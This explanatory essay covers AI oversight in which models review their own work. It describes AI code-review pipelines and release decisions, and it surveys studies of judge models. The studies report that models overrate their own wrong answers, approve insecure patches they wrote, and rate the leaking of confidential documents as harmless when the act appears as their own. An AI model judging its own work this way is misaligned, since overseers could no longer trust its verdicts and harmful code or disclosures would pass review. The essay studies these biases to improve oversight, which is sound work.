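# Separating the Roles of Participant and Judge in AI Oversight

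## What does it mean for one party to both compete and judge?

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, such as whether an answer is right, whether software is safe to run, or whether a new model is too dangerous to release. AI models now do a good deal of this checking, and the companies that build them do much of the rest. As a result, the party being judged is often also the judge, or is closely connected to it. An old legal maxim, *nemo judex in causa sua*, holds that no one should judge their own case, though the rule has limits.

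### One patch, from writing to release

Claude Code is a programming tool built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude also writes about 90 percent of the tool's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post by Wang (2026) with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes how a change to that code reaches the public.

Suppose Claude writes a small patch that corrects how a program counts the days between two dates, then runs the tests. A second agent (another running copy of a model, with its own task and tools) reads the patch in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it. The patch then becomes a pull request, a formal proposal to change the shared code. Automated tests run on every pull request, and a failure blocks it. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate pass checks for security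 holes. Finally, a classifier sorts the change by risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. As the software blogger paddo pointed out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewers are all Claude.

A bigger decision than the patch is whether the model itself is safe enough to release. Anthropic's published safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. One capability threshold is the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether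 the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a similar arrangement, in which an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

These two levels are connected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists pull request review among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's models. To the extent that Claude does that reviewing, its verdicts on its own code help support the company's verdict on Claude. The report also has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

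Five roles are at work in all this, and it helps to lay them out.

| Role | What the holder does | In the code review | In the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Produces the work or conduct under judgment | The Claude agent that wrote the patch | The model, and the company that wants to release it |
| Critic or tester | Looks for faults and gathers evidence | Claude agents hunting for bugs, plus automated tests | Mainly the company's own specialists |
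| Judge | Gives the verdict | Claude agents voting on each finding, plus human approvers where the risk calls for them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Standard-setter | Decides what counts as passing | The Claude Code team | The same two officers propose changes to the policy and the board approves them |
| Person who acts on the verdict | Merges, releases, delays or stops | The engineer responsible for the change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

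In the code review, one model fills most of the first three rows. In the release decision, two officers of the participant company fill the third and fifth rows and play some part in the fourth. People in the code review can also hold more than one role. Wang says the team wants most changes to go through with at most one person involved, and that person may be the author.

Other products combine more roles. In November 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Ship, whose agents can review a pull request, fix the problems and approve the change. If one agent does all of that, it approves code that it partly wrote. Kobie (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that Anthropic warned the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

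People build systems this way mostly because of volume. Anthropic's main code store took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, and nobody reads that many line by line. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests on Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. That counts in favour of the arrangement, although engineers only undo a change when somebody has noticed the fault.

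### How a model learns, and how another model grades it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts these weights. The first stage, pretraining, makes the model better at predicting each next word fragment in an enormous body of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has only been pretrained. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it answers George W. Bush but then goes on to text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

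That further training begins with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers, something scores each one, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This score, called the reward, is a number in a calculation, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to want it or know about it.

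The reward used to train a model can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. This reward model then does the scoring. For tasks with a checkable result, a program can compare the final answer with a key or run the code against tests. A language model can also do the scoring. Whatever supplies the reward is a judge in the full sense, and its errors affect more than a single grade because training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) sets out conditions under which the reward goes up during training while correctness goes down.

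A judge model is a language model with grading instructions. It may be a different model from the one it grades, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions that it may also be the same one. It works in one of three formats.

In pairwise comparison, the judge model gets a task and two answers and picks the better one. For the date patch, it would get two candidate patches and an instruction to weigh criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness. The format always produces a winner, even when both patches are broken.

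In direct scoring, the judge model receives one answer and gives it a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a sample prompt for a step-by-step analysis followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The scale doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, so the judge model may apply it inconsistently.

A rubric breaks the verdict into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patch handles leap years, accepts dates in either order, and leaves other functions alone. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this format removes both the direct comparison and the need to calibrate a score. The format also gives whoever writes the questions some of the power over the verdict. If no question mentions leap years, a patch that gets them wrong can still pass every question. A model that writes the rubric and then applies it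 therefore both sets the standard and judges against it.

Any of these judges may be given a correct answer, in which case its job is close to checking whether a response matches it. A judge's own knowledge and biases matter most when it is reference-free, meaning it has to work out the right answer itself.

### Ground truth and the false-positive rate

Measuring how good a judge is requires ground truth, which is a correct answer or a test result established without the judge. For example, tests that neither the writer nor the judge has seen might show that 60 of 100 patches work and 40 do not. The judge, reading the same patches, might accept 54 of the working ones and 10 of the broken ones.

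The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or unsafe outputs that the judge accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. The false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10 percent. Overall, the judge is right on 84 of the 100 outputs, but the figure that matters for safety is the quarter of broken patches it accepted.

The damage also depends on how good the participant is. If the writer gets worse, so that only 20 patches in 100 work, and the judge stays the same, the judge now accepts 18 good patches and 20 bad ones. More than half of the patches it accepts are broken, although its false-positive rate has not changed.

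In training, the two rates combine in a simple way. Suppose an accepted patch earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. A working patch then earns 0.90 on average and a broken one 0.25. The gap of 0.65 is what pushes the model towards working patches. In general the gap is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

A perfect judge gives a gap of 1. At 0 the reward carries no information about which patches work, and below 0 it pushes training in the wrong direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives this scaling under the condition that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. A judge that consistently misses one kind of fault breaks this condition, and the average gap can look good even while that fault earns full reward every time.

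Ground truth also depends partly on what the standard-setter chooses to count as correct. *Checking the Checkers* gives the example of a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning, which is a false positive if the aim was valid reasoning and a success if the aim was the answer. Similarly, a software patch can pass every test and still fail on a date that no test contains.

### Favouring a side and sharing its mistakes

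There are two reasons to keep a judge separate from a participant, and people often treat them as one. The judge may favour a side, or it may be impartial but make the same mistakes as the side it is judging.

Suppose the date patch treats every fourth year as a leap year. That works until 2100, which is not a leap year. A judge that favours the patch's author might see the fault but ignore it or penalise it too lightly. Researchers use the term self-preference bias for a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A judge that shares the author's mistaken belief that 2100 is a leap year would miss the fault even if it looked hard for one.

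Favouritism and shared mistakes therefore need different remedies. Hiding the author's name may help with favouritism, since a judge cannot easily favour a side it cannot identify, but it doesn't help a judge that has the wrong calendar. Bringing in a judge that knows the calendar addresses the shared mistake, but if that judge's employer earns a fee for every approval, the judge has a new reason to approve the patch.

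From the outside the two can look identical. Put the faulty patch next to a rival's correct one. The judge with the wrong calendar passes the patch that agrees with it and marks down the rival's for getting 2100 "wrong", exactly as a biased judge would. One way to tell them apart is to swap the names on the patches. If the verdict follows the name, the judge is favouring a side. If it stays with the faulty patch, the likelier explanation is that the judge has the same false belief as the author. (Real cases can be a mixture, and a judge may recognise an author's style without any name.)

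Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of having many reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses a fifth of all faulty patches. If five reviewers err independently, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the chance is still 1 in 5. This is the core of paddo's complaint about Anthropic's voting agents: "If Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it." The complaint is right about blind spots, but some errors are slips that one run of a model makes and the next does not, and five votes from the same model do help against those. How much they help overall depends on the mix of slips and blind spots, which this calculation can't determine.

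### Kinds of separation

"Independent review" can mean at least six different things, and an arrangement may have one of them and lack the other five.

- A different model: the judge runs on other weights than the participant. An older model from the same developer meets this description, and so does a competitor's, though the distance is hardly the same.
- Fresh context: the judge starts without the conversation in which the participant did the work. The second agent in the Claude Code pipeline has this. It keeps the first agent's arguments out of view, but if both agents run on the same weights, whatever the model has wrong it still has wrong.
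- Withheld information: the judge does not learn who produced the work, or what the author says in its defence, or what answer the author reached until the judge has committed to its own. This can remove a temptation. It can also remove something the judge needed, such as the reason for an odd-looking line of code.
- Different training history: the judge learned from other data, other human raters or other rewards. Two models with different names and makers may still have read much of the same internet, so this is a separate matter from having a different model.
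- Different incentive: the judge gains nothing from a particular verdict. For a person or a company that means money, career and friendships. For a model, the nearest equivalent is what its training rewarded, for instance agreeing with the author.
- Different authority: someone other than the participant has the power to set the standard, give the verdict or act on it.

Authority is the easiest of these to lose without noticing, because a review can be completed even if nobody has to act on it. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide for teams that want Claude to review their code, tells them to configure the repository so that no change can be merged without approval from a designated owner of that code. Without that requirement, a change can be merged despite a reviewer's objection.

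The same gap can exist at the company level. When Anthropic commissions an outside review of a risk report, its policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and lets them publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. This is a fairly strict separation of incentive, but the reviewers have no vote. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to release the model.

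## Do AI models favour their own answers when they grade?

When a language model compares its own answer with another model's, it tends to pick its own. This could be bias, but its answer could also simply be better. Since 2024 researchers have found ways to tell the two apart, and much of the apparent bias has turned out to have other explanations. Some of it remains, mainly in larger models. (In this literature, a model "prefers" or "recognises" a text if it gives that answer when someone asks. The words imply nothing about an inner life.)

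### Early evidence from news summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSUM, two collections in which every article comes with a summary written by a person. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which.

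Judge models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked every question twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results. When the order changed, Llama 2 changed its choice in 89 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58 percent and GPT-4 in 25 percent.

The experiment had no independent measure of which summary was better, but self-preference could still be detected by adding together the two models' probabilities. Suppose GPT-4 gives a 65 percent probability that its own summaries are better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives a 60 percent probability that its own are better than GPT-4's. The total is 125 percent. It would be 100 percent if both models judged fairly and agreed about quality, or if both guessed. In the experiment, the total for each pair of models was more than 100 percent, so at least one model in each pair was overrating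 its own summaries. The total doesn't show which one, or by how much.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. When asked which summary was its own, GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to pick out their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both were right more than 90 percent of the time. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, although the training had concerned only authorship, not quality.

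The researchers tested two other explanations for the stronger self-preference. The first was that fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, so the preference was deserved. But judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, by 54 percent to 46. The second was that any fine-tuning would raise self-preference. The researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and found the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference in these copies.

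They also ran a version of the name-swapping test, labelling each summary with a source that was sometimes false. On the XSUM articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the CNN/DailyMail articles, or for Llama 2 on either collection. The evidence therefore suggested favouritism but was inconsistent, and without ground truth nobody could tell how much of the preference was undeserved.

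### Deserved and undeserved preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, examined this question using tasks with known answers. The tasks were the 500 maths problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions from MMLU, and short programming tasks that tests can check. Eleven models acted as judges, and each compared its own answers with those of the same seven comparison models.

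For their main measures they kept only the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. They then asked two things.

- Legitimate self-preference ratio: when the judge picks its own answer, how often is its own answer the right one?
- Harmful self-preference propensity: when the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right, how often does the judge still pick its own?

A judge can have both a high legitimate ratio and a high harmful propensity. Suppose there are 100 such problems, and the judge's own answer is right on 95 of them. It picks its own answer on 92 of those 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. Its answer was right in 92 of the 96 cases where it picked itself, so its legitimate ratio is about 96 percent. Its harmful propensity is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent.

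The largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, showed a similar pattern. Its legitimate ratio on MATH500 was 97 percent, but when its own answer was wrong and a rival's was right, it still preferred its own 86 percent of the time. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, so most of the self-preference in strong models was deserved. Strong models were wrong less often, but when they were, they were more likely than weak ones to prefer their own answer.

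The 86 percent figure is an average over seven rivals. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Some of the 100 percent rates must come from only a few cases, because a strong model seldom fails a problem that a very weak one solves.

Ties also complicate the comparison between strong and weak judges. Chen and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the judge chose a different winner each time. A judge choosing at random would pick its own answer in both orders only a quarter of the time. Weak judges, whose choices often depend on the order, may therefore have low harmful scores partly because they produce many ties.

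Above all, the measure can't separate favouritism from mistakes that a model makes both when writing and when grading. A model that treated 2100 as a leap year when it wrote the date patch will probably choose its own patch for that reason alone.

### Do exact criteria remove the bias?

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests whether judges have less room for bias when they must answer precise yes-or-no questions. It uses twelve judge models. One part of the study uses 177 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, with 5,685 tests. Each test becomes one line of a rubric, and the judge has to decide whether a program passes it by reading the code. Running the program shows whether the judge is right.

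The measure starts from the false-positive rate, here the share of failed tests that the judge marks as passed. The researchers calculate it separately for each author and then divide:

self-preference ratio = (false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs) ÷ (average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs)

If a judge wrongly passes 3 percent of other models' failures and 4.5 percent of its own, the ratio is 4.5 ÷ 3 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to itself and to other models. The ratio improves on the harmful propensity because a judge that passes half of all failures, whoever wrote them, no longer looks biased.

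A ratio can also mislead, since rates of 0.3 percent and 0.2 percent give 1.5 too, but the difference would hardly matter in practice. These are the actual rates for six of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Own failures accepted | Unrelated models' failures accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
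| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1 by more than chance would explain. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so large partly because its denominator is tiny, but GPT-5 also wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed, or 38 percent. It was still the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97 percent of its verdicts right. Its own programs failed so few tests that these errors barely affected its overall accuracy.

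GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its failures may be subtler than those of other models and harder to spot. To account for this, the researchers looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 12.3 when it was Qwen 3 235B, so difficulty explains some of the gap, but far from all of it.

Even this comparison does not rule out shared mistakes, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote its program, it may misread it the same way when it checks, and a program built on that misreading will look correct. The same misreading would not hide a different fault in another model's program.

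The other two parts of the study gave smaller effects. In IFEval, a set of tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those results were clearly more than chance. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, based on 7 mistaken passes out of 32. Among the open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download), self-preference on IFEval was markedly worse when they compared two answers side by side than when they used a rubric or scored a single answer.

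The third part used HealthBench, which grades medical chat answers against criteria written by people. There is no ground truth for these grades, so a majority vote of five large judge models served as the reference. GPT-5 favoured its own answers by about 4.6 points out of 100, compared with how it graded other models. The small Gemma 3 4B favoured its own by almost 11 points, while Llama 4 Maverick did not favour its own at all. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals. A few points can decide which of two leading models ranks higher. However, these figures are only rough estimates of the bias, because the reference came from judge models, including an open-weight relative of GPT-5.

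### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the measured bias does not depend on whose answer is being graded. Harmful self-preference, by definition, only appears on questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that can't solve a problem is likely to struggle to tell which of two solutions is right. If it guesses, it will give its own wrong answer a probability of about 50 percent, and because the earlier measure had no control group, an experimenter may record this as bias.

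Their control works as follows.

1. Take a question where the judge's answer was wrong and a rival's was right, and record the probability that the judge gives to its own answer.
2. Find a third model that also got the question wrong.
3. Put the third model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own, against the same right answer, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

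A judge that is only guessing, or that falls for any plausible mistake, will give its own wrong answers about the same probability as other models' wrong answers. Only a higher probability for its own counts as self-preference. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 54.1 percent and other models' wrong answers 34.1 percent, a difference of 20 points, but this result is based on only 20 questions. The 54.1 percent is lower than the 86 percent in the earlier study partly because this study averages probabilities instead of counting final verdicts.

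The researchers applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including the news summaries and the tasks with known answers, with 37,448 comparisons in total. In the 50 experiments the paper lists apart from the news summaries, the control reduced the measured self-preference by an average of 89.6 percent, leaving 10.4 percent. This agrees with the paper's conclusion and with its introduction, which attributes 89.6 percent of the preference to the judge's uncertainty. The abstract, however, can be taken to mean that 89.6 percent of the preference survives the control.

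But this average doesn't describe individual models well. When a judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own, its self-preference counted as falling by more than 100 percent, which pulls the average up. Llama-3.2-3B's fell by 167 percent on the MMLU questions, for example. But Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31 and 40 percent of its original preference on each of the three tasks with known answers. Model size seems to matter a lot. On MMLU, the control reduced Llama-3.1-8B's preference from 35.5 points to 0.3, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B's only fell from 65.4 to 23.3. About half of all the experiments still showed more self-preference than chance would explain.

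The news summary results counted most against the original claim. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less probability than it gave other models' inferior summaries. GPT-4 may not have been biased against itself, because the replacement summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. One of those could lose to the same opponent as GPT-4's summary and still be the better of the two. Matching answers by whether they lost is less exact for summaries than for maths, where wrong answers are equally wrong. Still, the experiment that started the debate is now weak evidence for favouritism.

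One of the paper's robustness checks helps distinguish favouritism from shared mistakes. It repeats the test using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. In the date patch example, the judge compares a correct patch with each of two patches that treat 2100 as a leap year, one its own and one by another model. If the judge has the same false belief, that helps both wrong patches equally. Any remaining difference must come from something else, such as who wrote the patch or how it is written.

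Eight of the eleven judges showed no remaining preference for their own answers. Averaged over maths, factual questions and code, the other three still gave their own wrong answers more probability, by about 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. This is probably the best evidence so far that some large models favour their own answers beyond what their mistaken beliefs explain. But it comes from few questions, and the explanations that accompany the answers still differ.

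Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used a different control. Two strong models scored every answer, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in these pairs, then subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve its answers. Across 20 models, the more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. The study treats paired answers as equally good, but in some pairs one may have been better, because the two scoring models differed by more than a quarter of a point on about half of all answers.

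These studies disagree less than they appear to. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024, many of them small, and the self-preference that remained after their control was mostly in the larger ones. The rubric study included GPT-5. Its comparison of tests that two models had both failed is a similar control, and it still left a ratio well above 1. Someone who uses a small model as a judge should worry more about whether it can do the task than about whether it favours itself. For a very capable judge, both worries are reasonable.

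### Recognition and familiarity

Where self-preference remains, there are two competing explanations. One, from the news-summary study, is that judges favour outputs they recognise as their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* offers newer evidence for this. The researchers asked nine open-weight judges which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed to identify. On medical chat, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78.

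This is a large gap, but it doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A judge may label a program as its own and also rate it correct because the program solves the problem the way the judge would. Panickssery and colleagues had a related difficulty. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries preferred them more overall, but within single pairs of summaries, the link between recognising one and preferring it did not get noticeably stronger as recognition improved.

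The other explanation is familiarity. Researchers measure it by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is to a model. If a model gives each successive word fragment a probability of one in four, the text has a perplexity of 4; more predictable text scores lower. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model because it consists of fragments to which the model assigned a high probability. If judges score predictable text higher no matter who wrote it, they would favour their own answers even without recognising them.

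Comparing a judge's own outputs with others that are equally predictable to it tests whether familiarity explains the preference. If familiarity were the full explanation, the ratio should drop to 1. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the preference there. It was 1.03 on medical chat and slightly below 1 on the simple instructions, leaving little or no preference to explain. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

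Under either explanation, hiding the author's name can only partly reduce the bias, and the judges in the LiveCodeBench comparison favoured their own programs without being given a name. Self-attribution bias is a separate effect that occurs when the conversation tells the judge that the work is its own.

### Does it help to reason before the verdict?

One possible remedy is to have the judge reason before it answers. Chen and colleagues compared judges that gave an immediate verdict, judges that first wrote out their reasoning, and related models trained to reason at length. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B preferred its own wrong answer in 71 percent of cases when it gave an immediate verdict and in 56 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. The version trained to reason at length did so in 35 percent. Other models also improved, some by much more.

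Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison with their control in place and called the results inconsistent. On MATH500, the excess preference for the judge's own wrong answers was larger with reasoning for three of the five models they tested both ways. It rose from 9 points to 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, from slightly below zero to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B, and from slightly below zero to 4 for Llama-3.3-70B. But on the MMLU questions, the excess was smaller with reasoning for all five models, falling from 23 points to 10 for Llama-3.3-70B, and on the programming tasks it was smaller for four of the five. The runs with and without reasoning cover different numbers of cases, so small differences between them mean little.

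A third result seems to point the other way. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* also varied how much reasoning two commercial judges did on the simple instructions. On its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84 percent of verdicts right and had a self-preference ratio of about 1. When the researchers explicitly set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, its accuracy rose to 92 percent, but the ratio also rose, to about 1.6. GPT-5 showed no clear change.

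Part of the disagreement may come from how studies measure bias. Suppose a judge without reasoning accepts 30 percent of its own failures and 30 percent of everyone else's. With reasoning, it accepts 12 percent of its own and 8 percent of the others'. The ratio has risen from 1 to 1.5, so the bias is worse by that measure, but the judge now accepts far fewer of its own failures. This is an improvement for a developer who wants to keep broken patches out of a product, but a new problem for someone who uses the judge to rank its maker's model against competitors. No study has settled which kind of reasoning helps which kind of judge. Both the false-positive rate and the ratio are worth reporting, because the first measures how often the judge accepts failures and the second measures how much it favours its own.

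Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of choosing an overall winner, may also help. When Yang and colleagues tried this, self-preference fell by 31.5 percent on average. The method needs only a different prompt. Panels of judge models can also reduce the bias, though how well they work depends on how independent the members are.

### Giving the judge the answer

The most encouraging result comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), which found no sign that AI judges preferred their own answers or those of related models. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from national examinations in Taiwan and had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answer them at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers three times, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers, for a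 total of 3,456 grades. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2 percent.

This need not contradict the LiveCodeBench results, where judges favoured themselves despite perfectly objective criteria. Lin's rubrics contain detailed criteria and also the official answer, wherever the examiners published one. To find out which part mattered, Lin regraded twelve of the questions with parts of the rubric removed. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. On a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable, agreement was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 without the criteria. When Lin removed the official answer as well, agreement fell to 0.63 and scores rose by about 7 points out of 100.

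The programming judges had exact criteria but no reference answers, so nothing corrected their misunderstandings of the problem. An answer key helps with both causes of bad judgment. It corrects a judge that thinks 2100 is a leap year, and it leaves fewer decisions to a judge that favours its own work. A rubric that only requires the patch to "handle leap years correctly" helps much less.

With only 24 questions, Lin could have missed a small bias. The bigger limitation is that someone must already have the answer. Examination boards have answers for most questions, but they publish none for essays and translations, so eight of the 24 had no official answer. Research work is even less likely to have an answer key.

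## Can a model review its own work in the same conversation?

The easiest way to review a model's work is to ask the model to check it in the same conversation. For example, a developer types "now look for mistakes" after the model writes a patch, and the model answers with the whole exchange still in its context. Models tend to be more lenient in this position than when they review the identical patch in a new conversation. Researchers call this self-attribution bias, meaning that a model rates an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. It differs from self-preference bias, which concerns whose work a judge model overrates, because here the same work is rated differently depending on where it appears in the conversation.

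### One patch in three places

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text. Markers divide the text into turns and show whether each came from the user or the model, whose role is called "the assistant". In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same work in three formats.

- Same turn: the model writes a patch and rates it within one response.
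- Previous turn: the patch stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: a new conversation begins with a user message that contains the patch and asks for a rating, usually without naming an author. This is the baseline.

They also varied who had actually done the work. An evaluation is on-policy when a model rates its own output, and off-policy when it rates a fixed text by another model or a person. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. (The paper gives the total as ten but lists eleven.) These were the main tasks.

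| Setting | What the model judged | Whose work |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench collection, with tests as ground truth | Its own and other models' |
| Code risk | Patches with a security flaw, which the model rated for risk and approved or blocked | Its own and other models' |
| Computer use | 200 situations such as phishing emails and malware pop-ups | Fixed examples only |
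| Company email | An assistant's decision to forward confidential documents | Its own |

For code correctness, the researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests higher than a randomly chosen one that fails, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn.

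GPT-5's ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so changing the pass mark cannot restore its lost ability to tell them apart. General leniency would not produce this drop. If every rating rose by two points, the patches would stay in the same order, and a developer could raise the pass mark to compensate. Shared mistakes cannot explain the difference between formats either, because the weights were the same in all three, and GPT-5 did tell bad patches from good ones when they came from outside.

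The code-risk patches came from a more hostile set-up, in which the researchers put comments into the code that called for insecure practices, kept only the patches where the model had complied, and then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In the email tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as the model's own act. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Every model showed the bias in some tests, but it did not appear in every combination of model and task.

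### Why the position matters more than a label

One might expect a plain statement of authorship to have the same effect. It hardly had any. Khullar and colleagues left the insecure patches in the user's message and varied one sentence, so that the model read that it had written the patch, or that another model had, or nothing about the author. For a given model the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. (Labels are not always harmless. GPT-4 did follow them in one of the two collections of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used.)

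Khullar and colleagues suggest that having produced the work acts as a kind of commitment that colours the later judgment, but they leave the mechanism open. An earlier study goes some way towards filling it in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two positions. In one, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. If a model corrects the error in the first position and lets it pass in the second, it had the knowledge and failed to use it. The measure is

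blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) ÷ (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 times in 100 when the error is the user's, but 28 times in 100 when the error is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent.

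Training data is a likely cause. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of training examples. The median example had none in five ordinary collections, but the medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Most training examples show an assistant that gets things right the first time, so a model learns little about what to write after its own error and has more practice correcting users. This would also explain why a label does so little, because a sentence claiming that the model wrote the patch still leaves the patch in the user's message, where models normally correct faults.

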